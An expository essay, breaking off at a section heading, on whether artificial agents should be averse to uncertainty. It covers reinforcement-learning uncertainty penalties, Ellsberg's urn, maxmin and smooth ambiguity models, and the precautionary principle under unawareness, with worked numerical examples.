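# Should artificial agents avoid what they cannot predict? Uncertainty aversion as a default rule

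## What it means for an agent to be averse to uncertainty

An agent is averse to uncertainty if it ranks an option lower because it knows little about the option's possible outcomes or how likely they are. Economists first studied this attitude in people, many of whom would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of coloured balls than on one with an unknown mix. Computer scientists build it into machines deliberately. A program that learns from limited data will eventually consider an action whose results it cannot predict, and its designers must decide beforehand whether that uncertainty should count against the action, count in its favour, or make no difference.

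One proposal is that an uncertain agent should hold back by default, unless it has specific grounds to act. Whether that is reasonable depends a good deal on what "uncertainty" means, because the word covers several things that don't always occur together in practice.

### Agents, rewards and values

Most of the formal work is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. The agent is whatever makes the decisions. At each step it observes a state, which describes the current situation, such as the position of a self-driving car or the health of a patient. It then takes an action, such as prescribing a drug, and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. The environment moves to a new state, usually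 partly by chance, and the cycle repeats. A policy is the agent's rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action.

An expected value is an average weighted by probability, so a bet that pays 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 0.3. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ is the expected total of all the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

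$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

An agent that knew how its environment worked could compute these values, but in practice it has to estimate them from data. In online learning, the agent collects the data itself while acting, so it must divide its time between trying new actions and using what it has already learned. In offline learning, it gets a fixed dataset produced by other people's or programs' decisions and cannot collect more. Its estimates then depend heavily on coverage, which is how well the data include the situations a policy would encounter and the actions it would take. Records from a hospital that never prescribed a certain drug give no coverage of a policy that prescribes it.

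### Five kinds of uncertainty

An agent betting on a fair coin knows everything relevant to the bet but still cannot predict which side will come up. This kind of uncertainty, in which the agent knows the probabilities, is called risk.

If the agent is instead given a coin of unknown bias, the same two outcomes are possible, but the agent doesn't know their probabilities. This is called ambiguity. Experience can reduce ambiguity, but it can't make the toss itself less random. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates this with a similar coin. Someone who has tossed it a thousand times has a good idea of its bias, but the next toss is just as random as before. Machine learning researchers call the uncertainty that more data would reduce epistemic, and the uncertainty that no data would remove aleatoric. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues,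 2023) gives the example of a car. There is aleatoric uncertainty about its speed, because pressing the accelerator with the same force never produces exactly the same speed twice. If the engineers know only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, their uncertainty about its weight is epistemic, because they could remove it by weighing the car.

Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on the model. A person who knew the full physical state of a spinning coin could predict its landing better than by guessing. As *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, what had looked like chance then turns out to be ignorance. For a working agent, the useful question is whether more data of the kind it can collect would reduce the uncertainty.

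Unawareness is a deeper kind of uncertainty than either. An agent that models a coin toss as heads or tails assigns no probability at all to the coin rolling down a drain. Another thousand tosses would sharpen its estimate of the coin's bias, but it would stay unaware of the drain unless the coin happened to roll into it. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could take that possibility into account in its current decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of unawareness to reinforcement learning in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*. Their agent has value estimates only for the states it is aware of, its "aware domain", but an action can land it in a state outside that domain, as when a spacecraft leaves the only planet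 it has explored.

Two further properties are easier for a program to measure, so they are often used in place of the others. Novelty is how much the agent's present situation differs from its past experience. A hotel's empty ballroom is novel to a cleaning robot that has only worked in hotel bedrooms, but it is harmless and easy to predict. Unpredictability is how far off the agent's best forecast of its next observation tends to be. The fair coin is unpredictable, however familiar it is. Leaves moving outside a window are also unpredictable, even though no reward depends on them. Unpredictability therefore differs from risk, which matters to the agent only through what it stands to gain or lose.

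A familiar, predictable situation can also have an outcome that nobody thought of. For example, a bridge that has carried the same lorry every morning for ten years is still familiar and predictable on the morning it collapses.

### The penalised objective

The usual way to make an agent averse to uncertainty is to have it choose the action $a$ with the highest

$$\hat{V}(a) - \lambda\, U(a)$$

where $\hat{V}(a)$ is the estimated value of the action, $U(a)$ is a measurement of the agent's uncertainty about it, and $\lambda$ is a constant that sets how much estimated value the agent will give up to avoid one unit of uncertainty. The product $\lambda U(a)$ is the uncertainty penalty. With $\lambda$ at zero, and with estimates that average over the agent's beliefs about the world, the result is a Bayes-neutral agent. Choosing by a deliberately low estimate goes by the name of pessimism. Reverse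 the sign, so that uncertainty earns a bonus, and the agent is optimistic, which is common in online learning because it pushes the agent to try things. A stricter relative of the penalty is the maxmin rule. The agent keeps a whole set of probability distributions that might be correct, works out the lowest expected value that each option has over the set, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest.

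Chen and colleagues work through a simple penalty for a choice among $A$ options, when each trial returns the option's average reward plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An option that appears $N$ times in the data loses

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4A/\delta)}{N}}$$

from its observed average, where $\delta$ is the probability of error that the designer will tolerate. With two options and $\delta$ at 0.1, an option with 100 trials loses about 0.30 and one with 10,000 trials about 0.03. For an option with no trials the penalty is infinite, so no estimate, however rosy, can rescue it. In tasks with many steps, designers often subtract the penalty from the reward at each step instead, as in *MOPO* (2020), an early method for offline learning. The agent then steers clear of long routes through uncertain territory as well as of single uncertain moves.

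The formula stays the same whatever $U$ measures. The behaviour does not.

| What $U$ measures | What the agent avoids | Effect of more data on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: the spread of rewards under known probabilities | Gambles, including those it understands completely | None |
| Ambiguity: the spread of plausible probabilities | Options on which it has little evidence | Shrinks towards zero |
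| Novelty: rarity of past visits, or distance from past data | Unvisited places, harmless ones included | Shrinks with each visit, whether or not the visit was informative |
| Unpredictability: the expected error of its forecasts | Noisy surroundings, such as crowds | Shrinks only so far as the errors came from ignorance |

Unawareness has no row in the table because it can't be measured directly. An outcome missing from the agent's model is also missing from $U$. A designer who worries about such outcomes has to penalise something else, typically novelty or epistemic uncertainty, and hope that it is high in the situations where they could occur.

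Researchers also disagree about what a given penalty measures. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, note that earlier work interpreted it as aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty, or a mixture. They use ensemble disagreement, training many models separately on the same data and measuring the spread of the models' average predictions, expecting the models to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce. However, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several penalties of this family and found them good at identifying where the model's predictions were wrong, but less accurate at identifying places far from the training data.

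Even "epistemic uncertainty" has rival definitions. Suppose an agent knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails. The two remaining hypotheses make opposite predictions, so a measure based on disagreement between hypotheses is at its maximum. But the agent has ruled out all but two possible biases, so its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero on another well-founded definition. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers quantify uncertainty, uses a case of this form to show that epistemic uncertainty can be high or low depending on the definition.

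$\lambda$ has no natural size either, because it depends on the units of $U$. Ni and colleagues divide $U$ by its average over the dataset so that a given $\lambda$ means roughly the same thing across tasks. Designers mostly choose $\lambda$ by trial and error. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), a study of a walking robot, a value of 0.5 penalized uncertainty too little, and a value of 2 already made the robot too cautious.

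An uncertainty penalty differs from a side-effect penalty, which penalizes the agent for disturbing its surroundings even when it foresees the disturbance exactly. It also differs from a hard safety constraint, which forbids listed states regardless of the reward for entering them.

### A known arm and an arm never tried

Ni and colleagues illustrate the effect of $\lambda$ with a small problem. An agent chooses between two levers, called "arms" after those on slot machines. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. The second also gives 1 or nothing, but the agent does not know the probability. The agent's dataset contains only pulls of the first arm, and the agent will make 100 pulls of its own after training. When the researchers trained an ensemble on such data, its members' predictions were similar for the known arm and varied widely for the untried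 one, where the measured uncertainty was about ten times as large. They then compared agents with and without a penalty.

The arithmetic needs some numbers, and these are chosen only for illustration. Let the measured uncertainty be 0.03 for the known arm and 0.30 for the untried arm, and let $v$ be the agent's estimate of what the untried arm pays on average. For a single pull, the known arm scores $0.5 - 0.03\lambda$ and the untried arm $v - 0.30\lambda$. The agent refuses the untried arm whenever

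$$\lambda > \frac{v - 0.5}{0.27}$$

If the agent thinks every payout probability equally likely, $v$ is 0.5 and any positive $\lambda$ makes it refuse. If it has some reason to expect 0.6, it refuses only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.37. At 0.8, $\lambda$ must be above about 1.1.

With 100 pulls ahead, trying the untried arm has a second benefit, because the agent can keep the arm if it proves good and drop it if it does not. With a modest penalty, the agent may therefore make a few exploratory pulls. But if it applies the same penalty on every pull, without measuring its uncertainty again, even an arm that always paid would score only $1 - 0.30\lambda$. This falls below the known arm's score once $\lambda$ passes about 1.85, and the agent then never tries the arm because nothing it could discover would make a pull worthwhile under its scoring rule. Under the maxmin rule, if the agent's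 set of distributions includes an arm that never pays, the untried arm's lowest expected value is zero, so the agent chooses the known arm, with its value of 0.5, from the start.

These calculations don't use the untried arm's actual chance of giving a reward, so an agent with a large enough $\lambda$ refuses the arm whether it always gives a reward or never does.

### The argument for the default

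The case for such refusals has a precedent in environmental policy, where the precautionary principle advises against actions whose harms nobody can yet assess. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, interpret that principle as a rule of thumb for decision-makers of limited foresight who may meet unfavourable surprises. An artificial agent is a decision-maker of limited foresight too. Spelled out for such an agent, the argument has five premises:

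1. Ignorance may count against an option. An agent that ranks one option below another only because it knows less about it is not thereby irrational.
2. Unforeseen outcomes are worse, on average, than foreseen ones.
3. Measured uncertainty is high where those outcomes lie, so that a penalty on the measurement falls on the right options.
4. A secure option exists: the agent can take some available action whose consequences it understands well and can accept.
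5. The harm that the agent avoids outweighs the reward and the learning that it gives up.

If all five hold, an agent should subtract an uncertainty penalty unless it has particular grounds not to.

The premises concern different kinds of uncertainty. The first is mostly about ambiguity, which decision theorists have argued over for decades. The second is about unawareness. Zhu and colleagues adopt a formal version of this premise, which they call the homeland condition: with high probability, no state outside the agent's awareness is worth more than the average state inside it. The third has to connect the second to a quantity a program can compute, such as ensemble disagreement or a count of past visits. The last two depend on the agent's circumstances, so they could hold for a surgical robot but fail for a program that plays chess against itself.

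In the two-arm problem, the known arm is the secure option, but there is no serious harm to avoid, since the worst outcome of the untried arm is a payoff of zero. Suppose instead that the untried arm also causes a loss of 50 once in 500 pulls, and that nobody thought to include this loss in the model. The agent estimates that the untried arm pays 0.6 on average, 0.1 more than the known arm. The loss lowers the true average by 0.1, which cancels that advantage, but the agent cannot allow for a loss it has never conceived of. A penalty with $\lambda$ at 0.37 also lowers the untried arm's value by about 0.1 relative to the known arm, so an agent with that penalty ranks the two arms as it would if it had known about the loss.

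## Is it rational to prefer known probabilities?

May an agent rank one option below another only because it knows less about it? Economists and philosophers have argued about this mostly for ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown, and mostly with one example. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion unknown to the player. The player bets on the colour of one ball drawn at random, for a prize worth 1.

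The player chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black, and also between a bet on red-or-yellow and a bet on black-or-yellow. Most people choose red and black-or-yellow, the two bets whose chances of winning they know.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

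No single probability distribution fits both choices. A player who prefers red to black must think red is more likely, so $P(r) > P(b)$. A player who prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow must think $P(b) + P(y) > P(r) + P(y)$. Subtracting $P(y)$ from both sides gives $P(b) > P(r)$, which contradicts the first choice. Risk aversion can't explain the pattern either. Every bet pays the prize or nothing, so a risk-averse player with definite probabilities would still take whichever bet was more likely to win.

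The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, an outcome that two options share should not affect the choice between them. It is one of a short list of conditions in a theorem the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954. Anyone whose preferences satisfy them all acts as if maximising expected utility under one probability distribution, where utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome. If the ball is yellow, red and black both lose, while red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow both win. The two choices differ only in this shared outcome, so a player who picks red over black should also pick red-or-yellow over black-or-yellow.

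### Two rules that fit the choices

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler weakened Savage's axioms and derived the maxmin rule from what remained. If $C$ is the agent's set of probability distributions, the value of an option $f$ is

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

where $u$ is utility. For the urn, $C$ contains every mix of the 60 unknown balls, from no black to all black. The last column of the table then gives the values. Red beats black by 1/3 to 0, and black-or-yellow beats red-or-yellow by 2/3 to 1/3.

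The maxmin rule looks only at the worst distribution in the set. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a gentler model in 2005, usually called the smooth model. Its agent gives each candidate distribution $P_i$ a probability $\mu_i$ of being correct, and values an option at

$$V(f) = \sum_i \mu_i\, \phi\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[u(f)]\big)$$

The function $\phi$ curves downwards, so an option loses more from a bad candidate than it gains from an equally good one. Suppose the agent thinks that the 60 balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability, and let $\phi$ be the square root. Red scores 0.58 and black 0.41, while black-or-yellow scores 0.82 and red-or-yellow 0.79. The agent again makes Ellsberg's choices, though the scores in the second choice are now close. If $\phi$ were a straight line, the agent would be Bayes-neutral and indifferent in both cases.

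The smooth model closely resembles the uncertainty penalty, which subtracts a multiple of ensemble disagreement. When the candidates' estimates of an option's value differ only a little, the curve has almost the same effect as averaging those estimates and subtracting a multiple of their variance.

### Paying not to know

Preferring known probabilities becomes a problem when the agent can learn something before it bets. Suppose someone draws the ball, looks at it, and offers to tell the agent whether it is yellow. The agent will then choose between betting on red-or-yellow and betting on black-or-yellow. Both bets win if the ball is yellow, so the information can matter only if it isn't.

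Without the news, a maxmin agent takes black-or-yellow, which it values at 2/3. If it then learns that the ball is not yellow, the usual procedure is to update every distribution in the set separately by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. If the urn holds $B$ black balls, the chance of red among the balls that aren't yellow is $30/(30+B)$. As $B$ increases from 0 to 60, this chance falls from 1 to 1/3, and the chance of black rises from 0 to 2/3. The lowest values are therefore 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent switches to red.

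Betting on black-or-yellow was attractive because each missing black ball meant one more yellow ball, so 60 balls won whatever the mix. The news rules out yellow, so the number of winning balls now depends on the mix. It also leaves the agent less certain about red, whose chance was exactly 1/3 before and is now somewhere between 1/3 and 1. Philosophers call this widening dilation.

An agent that foresees the switch can work out that hearing the news will leave it with a bet that wins if the ball is red or yellow. Today it values that bet at only 1/3 of the prize. Without the news, it will hold the bet on black or yellow, which it values at 2/3. It would therefore pay up to a third of the prize not to be told.

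An agent with an uncertainty penalty can do the same. Suppose it assigns probability 0.45 to all 60 balls being black and 0.55 to all 60 being yellow. Let $U$ be the standard deviation of a bet's winning chance across those two cases, and let $\lambda$ be 0.5. Red-or-yellow has an average winning chance of 0.70 but scores 0.53 after the penalty. Black-or-yellow has no penalty and scores 0.67. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, red has an average chance of 0.53 and black 0.47. The penalties are now equal, because whatever raises one chance lowers the other by the same amount. The agent therefore switches to red, though it would have given up as much as 0.13 in score to avoid the news.

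An expected utility maximiser never does this. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower such an agent's expected utility. Let $e$ stand for the possible pieces of news and $a$ for the available actions:

$$\max_a \sum_e P(e)\, \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid e] \;\le\; \sum_e P(e)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid e]$$

The left side is the value of picking one action before the news arrives, and the right side is the value of picking the best action for each piece of news. The right side can't be smaller, since the agent can pick the same action every time. The proof assumes that the agent gives up nothing to get the information and that getting it changes nothing else, such as the behaviour of an opponent who sees the agent looking. It also assumes that the agent uses a single distribution $P$ throughout. A maxmin agent may judge each option by a different distribution,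 and may change which distribution it uses after the news, so the inequality is not guaranteed to hold for it.

### What the ways out cost

The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein see this as a reason to reject the urn choices themselves in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008; published in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*). They take their test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, who count a choice as rational if the person who made it would not regret it after someone explained its implications. A statistician who would rather not look at free data, they argue, should be embarrassed. They also argue that each known way of avoiding this result has a different embarrassing implication.

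Suppose the agent fails to foresee the switch. It can take the red-or-yellow bet for free, or pay 0.01 to learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing. It plans to end up with black-or-yellow, so it pays. But if it then learns that the ball is not yellow, it picks red. Whatever the ball's colour, it ends up 0.01 worse off than if it had taken the free bet.

The agent could instead keep to its plan by discarding whichever distributions would make it switch, as Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed. In the 90-ball urn, it would have to drop every mix with fewer than 15 black balls. With 15 as the minimum, the lowest chance of black is 15 in 45, the same as the lowest chance of red. But learning that the ball is not yellow doesn't rule out the dropped mixes, and whether the agent drops them depends on what it did earlier. Suppose it can bet on red or black after learning that the ball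 is not yellow, and can pay 0.3 beforehand for an extra prize on yellow. It buys the extra prize, because black-or-yellow is worth 0.37 after the price and red alone only 0.33. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, it follows its plan and bets on black. If the price had been 0.4, it would have declined and then bet on red after learning the same thing, so its bet depends on money it can't get back.

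Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restrict the set of distributions so that the agent's plans and later choices always agree. The urn's set meets their condition, called rectangularity, if the agent will learn whether the ball is red, but not if it will learn whether the ball is yellow. In the second case, the set could be enlarged to meet the condition by including every combination of a possible chance of yellow with a possible chance of black given that the ball is not yellow. But the enlarged set would include an urn in which all 90 balls are red, so the lowest value of a bet on black or yellow would fall from 2/3 to 0. The agent would keep to its plans only by ignoring its knowledge that 60 of the 90 balls win this bet.

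### Siniscalchi's reply

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts the calculations but denies that they are embarrassing. A theorist would like three things: freedom to describe any attitude to ambiguity, agents that judge each decision only by what can still happen, and agents that carry out their plans. Theorists already knew that no theory has all three in full. Siniscalchi regards Al-Najjar and Weinstein's preference for the last two as a matter of taste, and thinks other people may reasonably give up one of them to keep the first.

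On this view, the agent pays to avoid the news because, after hearing it, the agent would choose by its later ranking of the bets instead of its present one. Staying ignorant is the only way it can hold itself to its present ranking. If it could commit to a complete plan in advance, information would never hurt it, because it could plan to ignore whatever it heard.

A variation on the game, adapted from Siniscalchi's, separates the two effects. The agent chooses between red-or-yellow and black alone. Without news, the maxmin agent takes red-or-yellow, worth 1/3. If it will hear whether the ball is yellow before choosing, and can commit itself, it can plan to take red-or-yellow if the ball is yellow and black otherwise. That plan wins on black and on yellow, so it is worth 2/3, twice the value without the news. If the agent can't commit itself, it picks red-or-yellow on hearing "not yellow",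 and this later choice loses the value of the information, bringing the game back to 1/3.

Commitment is often easy for a program. A designer can compute a whole policy before the program acts and forbid any revision, whereas an agent that replans after every observation will make the switch. But the fixed policy makes the agent bet on black when its scoring rule ranks red higher, as in the example of the extra prize. Siniscalchi is uneasy about that too. If an agent discards distributions to protect its plan, the same news can leave it facing ambiguity in one problem and none in another, although ambiguity is supposed to depend on what the agent knows.

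Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the appeal to commitment. They grant that it makes sense to bind oneself against an opponent, or to flush one's cigarettes, because argument can't remove an opponent or a craving. But they argue that an agent with a poor way of modelling uncertainty could just adopt a better one. Siniscalchi answers that the theorist should assume the agent has already had its chance to reconsider and has kept its preferences. That answer works better for people than for machines, whose designers can rewrite the scoring rule whenever they dislike its consequences. The obvious rewrite is to give the agent a single prior, meaning one probability distribution that it holds before seeing the evidence, but the designer then has to find one.

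### When there is no basis for a prior

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that sometimes no prior is defensible. They imagine a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows either probability. The official could pick two numbers and maximise expected utility. This would satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but the official could not explain to bereaved parents where the numbers came from.

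Gilboa and colleagues argue that the axioms require only consistency. A person who gives zero probability to smoking being harmful can satisfy them all, and will go on giving it zero probability whatever the evidence. Rational beliefs must also fit the evidence, and when the evidence doesn't settle a probability, the two requirements can conflict. The paper concludes that there may then be no perfectly rational choice. People usually fall back on a default, such as common medical practice, or on the worst case. Gilboa and colleagues admit that defaults can look like mere attachment to the status quo and that the maxmin rule violates the sure-thing principle, but they think an arbitrary prior is no better.

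They also think that the sure-thing principle is less binding in some problems than in others. In Ellsberg's second experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour they bet on. To show that this breaks the principle, a theorist has to define events such as "red from the known urn and black from the unknown one, or the reverse". The player draws from only one urn, so never finds out whether such an event occurred. An agent choosing between a familiar lever and an untried one is in a similar position, since it never learns what the lever it didn't pull would have paid. This defence of the preference for known chances is weaker for the three-colour urn, because anyone who looks at the ball can see whether it is yellow.

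Truman Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* turns the fallback on a default into a formal rule. (Economists often call ambiguity "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921.) The agent keeps a set of distributions, as under maxmin, but it leaves the status quo only for an option with a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. An agent that holds the bet on red won't exchange it for black, or black for red if it holds black, so the rule favors the status quo rather than known probabilities. If the status quo is a plan to bet on black-or-yellow, the agent keeps to it even after learning that the ball is not yellow, because red is better under some mixes and black under others. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expressly leave Bewley's approach out of their critique. The rule's weakness is that the agent's choices depend on what counts as the status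 quo, and an artificial agent may not have an obvious one.

### A maxmin agent against a Bayesian

In a series of four posts in 2014, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares considered the maxmin rule as a design for an agent. Much of the series is a debate with an advocate of the rule whom Soares calls Sir Percy. In one game, a coin has a chance of heads somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a bet on either side costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if it wins. Sir Percy refuses each bet on its own because it loses 6 cents on average at the worst possible bias, but he accepts the two together for a certain gain of 10 cents. A Bayesian who puts the chance of heads at 0.5 expects to gain 5 cents from either bet, and so accepts whichever is offered.

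Soares (2014) rejects the rule for ideal agents in the last post, *Knightian uncertainty*. One of the arguments uses a game with two boxes, each with two drawers. The player must choose drawer A or B without knowing which box they face.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | lose $1,000 with probability 99%, gain $99,300 with 1% (average gain $3) | gain $2 |
| Box 2 | lose $1,000 with probability 99%, gain $99,500 with 1% (average gain $5) | gain $10 |

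The lowest expected value is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B. A maxmin agent therefore opens drawer A, and 99 times out of 100 it loses $1,000. The rule protects only against ambiguity, and here the risk comes from known probabilities. A Bayesian that valued money in proportion to its amount and thought box 1 nearly certain would open the same drawer, so the game doesn't show that maxmin is more reckless than the alternative. But a designer who wants an agent to avoid large losses can't rely on ambiguity aversion alone. Soares would build the caution into the utilities, by making a large loss count more than in proportion to its size in dollars.

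Another objection is that the set of distributions may be too wide. Suppose a tennis match is over, and the agent has a logical formula that is true if and only if a particular player won, but has not yet worked out whether it is true. The right probability is either 0 or 1. If the agent's set contains both, it will refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one in its favour. Soares also complains that a maxmin agent has to play defensively for ever, however favourable its environment. That is fair if the set never changes. But if the agent can update the distributions in its set on the coin's tosses, the range of plausible biases will narrow and it will start to bet.

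Soares recommends the rule to some people as a rough guide, because people are overconfident and the bets others offer them tend to be bad. On this view, an ideal agent would need no special rule for ambiguity. It would become defensive when it saw evidence of an adversary and stop when that evidence went away.

### A taste, a mistake or a response?

Many economic models treat ambiguity aversion as a taste, like a dislike of risk. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think it is usually a habit applied in the wrong place. Outside the laboratory, people who offer bets often know more than the people who take them, or can influence the odds. A used-car buyer is wise to assume the worst about what the seller hasn't mentioned. Subjects in experiments may be just as suspicious of an urn that nobody has tampered with.

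In a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy, about 80% of the subjects were ambiguity-averse. Halevy also tested whether subjects could reduce a two-stage gamble with known probabilities to a single chance, for example by treating half a chance of half a chance as a quarter. Of those who could, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who couldn't were averse to it. This is strong evidence that ambiguity aversion is associated with difficulty combining probabilities, at least among Halevy's subjects. It's weaker evidence that the aversion comes from suspicion of the experimenter, because someone can be bad at multiplying probabilities without being suspicious.

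Siniscalchi doubts that most subjects, across several countries and age groups, are acting out of misplaced habit, and notes that some experimenters have tried to control for it. Mukerji, one of the inventors of the smooth model, replied to Al-Najjar and Weinstein in *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* that many of their key arguments miss the newer models, and that Ellsberg's urns are too narrow a test of why reasonable people might be sensitive to ambiguity. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing a gap in Bayesian theory, which has no account of what makes a belief reasonable. The practical question is still open. The legal scholar Sunstein ends *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) with what he calls a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

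Caution is uncontroversial when there really is an adversary. Suppose that whoever fills the urn sees the bet first and wants the player to lose. They will leave out black balls if the player bets on black, and yellow balls if the player bets on red-or-yellow. An expected utility maximiser who knows this chooses red over black and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow, as Ellsberg's players do, without needing a set of distributions. The investment scholar Richard Zeckhauser, whom Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite, suggests that investors are often too trusting when the other side may know more and too timid when both sides are equally ignorant. An agent that applied one fixed penalty to everything unfamiliar would make both mistakes.

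The designer of an artificial agent chooses $\lambda$ and needs a reason for the choice, so it isn't enough to call uncertainty aversion a taste. The best reason in this debate is missing information. An agent whose evidence doesn't support any particular prior can rank options by their known chances without being irrational, provided that its designer accepts that it will sometimes avoid free information or keep to a plan it no longer favours. That is enough for the premise that ignorance *may* count against an option, but it doesn't show that ignorance should, or by how much. That depends on whether the outcomes an agent knows little about tend to be bad. The urn example can't show whether they do, because the player knows every colour that could be drawn.

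## Consequences the agent has not conceived of

An agent deciding about a new drug or a new dam, unlike Ellsberg's player, has to list the possible outcomes itself, and it may leave out the one that matters most.

Suppose an agent must approve or refuse a construction project that would bring a benefit of 10. It knows of one kind of damage, which would cause a loss of 10 and has occurred in one out of five similar projects. It therefore values approval at $10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 8$ and refusal at 0. But the project could also cause another kind of damage that nobody has thought of, with a loss of 200.

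An uncertainty penalty based on ensemble disagreement would miss that damage. If the agent trains its models on plenty of records from similar projects, every model will put the chance of the known damage near 0.2 and the chance of the unknown damage at zero. The models will disagree little, so the penalty will be small. A maxmin agent does little better. Even if its set of distributions includes every possible chance of the known damage, from 0 to 1, the worst case it considers is a benefit of 10 and a cost of 10. It therefore values approval at 0, the same as refusal, although the project could leave it 190 worse off.

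### How an agent can tell that its list is incomplete

The agent can't name the missing outcome, but it may know that it has missed things before. In *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, a companion to their paper on the precautionary principle, Grant and Quiggin show that under the standard logic of belief and awareness, an agent cannot believe that there are propositions it is unaware of. They rely on induction instead. A claim has inductive support if it was true on some past occasion and, as far as the agent can now tell, was never false. An agent that has discovered new possibilities in the past knows that "there are possibilities I am unaware of" was once true of it. It can also learn from watching other people overlook things.

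Past experience can also suggest when an agent's list of possible outcomes is likely to be incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson propose that an agent should expect to discover new possibilities when it does something unprecedented, or when a decision is more complicated than those it has handled without surprises. They describe how Australia released a moth in the 1920s to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The moth eradicated the cactus, but some of the country's other attempts to control pests with imported species went badly. An official considering another imported species therefore has good reason to think the list of outcomes is too short, even without knowing what to add.

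The agent can infer from this kind of support that unlisted outcomes probably exist, but not how likely they are or how much harm they would do.

### A project with a hidden hazard

Grant and Quiggin built their model of the precautionary principle around a decision like the one above, with variables in place of the illustrative numbers used here. They describe the decision both as a fully informed observer would (the full game) and as the agent conceives of it (the perceived game).

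In the full game, chance moves first and settles what the project would do.

| What chance selects | Probability | Damage if approved | What a study would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| High damage | 0.08 | 200 | The high-damage hazard |
| No damage, though the high-damage hazard is present | 0.32 | 0 | The high-damage hazard |
| Low damage | 0.12 | 10 | Only the low-damage hazard |
| No damage, with only the low-damage hazard present | 0.48 | 0 | Only the low-damage hazard |

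The agent then decides whether to pay 1 for a study, and afterwards whether to approve the project. The study identifies the hazard but doesn't show whether it will cause damage. Either hazard has a one-in-five chance of causing damage.

The perceived game contains only the last two rows, with their probabilities scaled up to 0.2 and 0.8. If the agent pays for the study, it becomes aware of the full game. If it approves the project without the study, it learns about the high-damage hazard only when the damage happens.

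Grant and Quiggin compare several rules. The naive Bayesian rule is to maximise expected payoff in the perceived game, as if nothing were missing from it. An agent following this rule never pays for the study, because it thinks it already knows what the study would find. It approves the project and expects a payoff of 8. The secure rule is to refuse the project without a study, which yields 0 whatever the agent has overlooked. A third rule is to study first, then approve the project unless the study finds the high-damage hazard.

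The full game gives different values. Blind approval is worth

$$10 - 0.08 \times 200 - 0.12 \times 10 = -7.2$$

If the agent studies first, it has a 0.4 chance of finding the high-damage hazard, in which case it refuses and loses only the 1 spent on the study. Otherwise it approves and expects $10 - 2 - 1 = 7$. The expected value of studying first is therefore $0.6 \times 7 - 0.4 \times 1 = 3.8$. The last column below repeats the calculation with high damage set at 60 instead of 200.

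| Rule | Value in the agent's own model | True value, high damage 200 | True value, high damage 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 8 | −7.2 | 4.0 |
| Study first | 7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Refuse without a study | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Two precautionary principles

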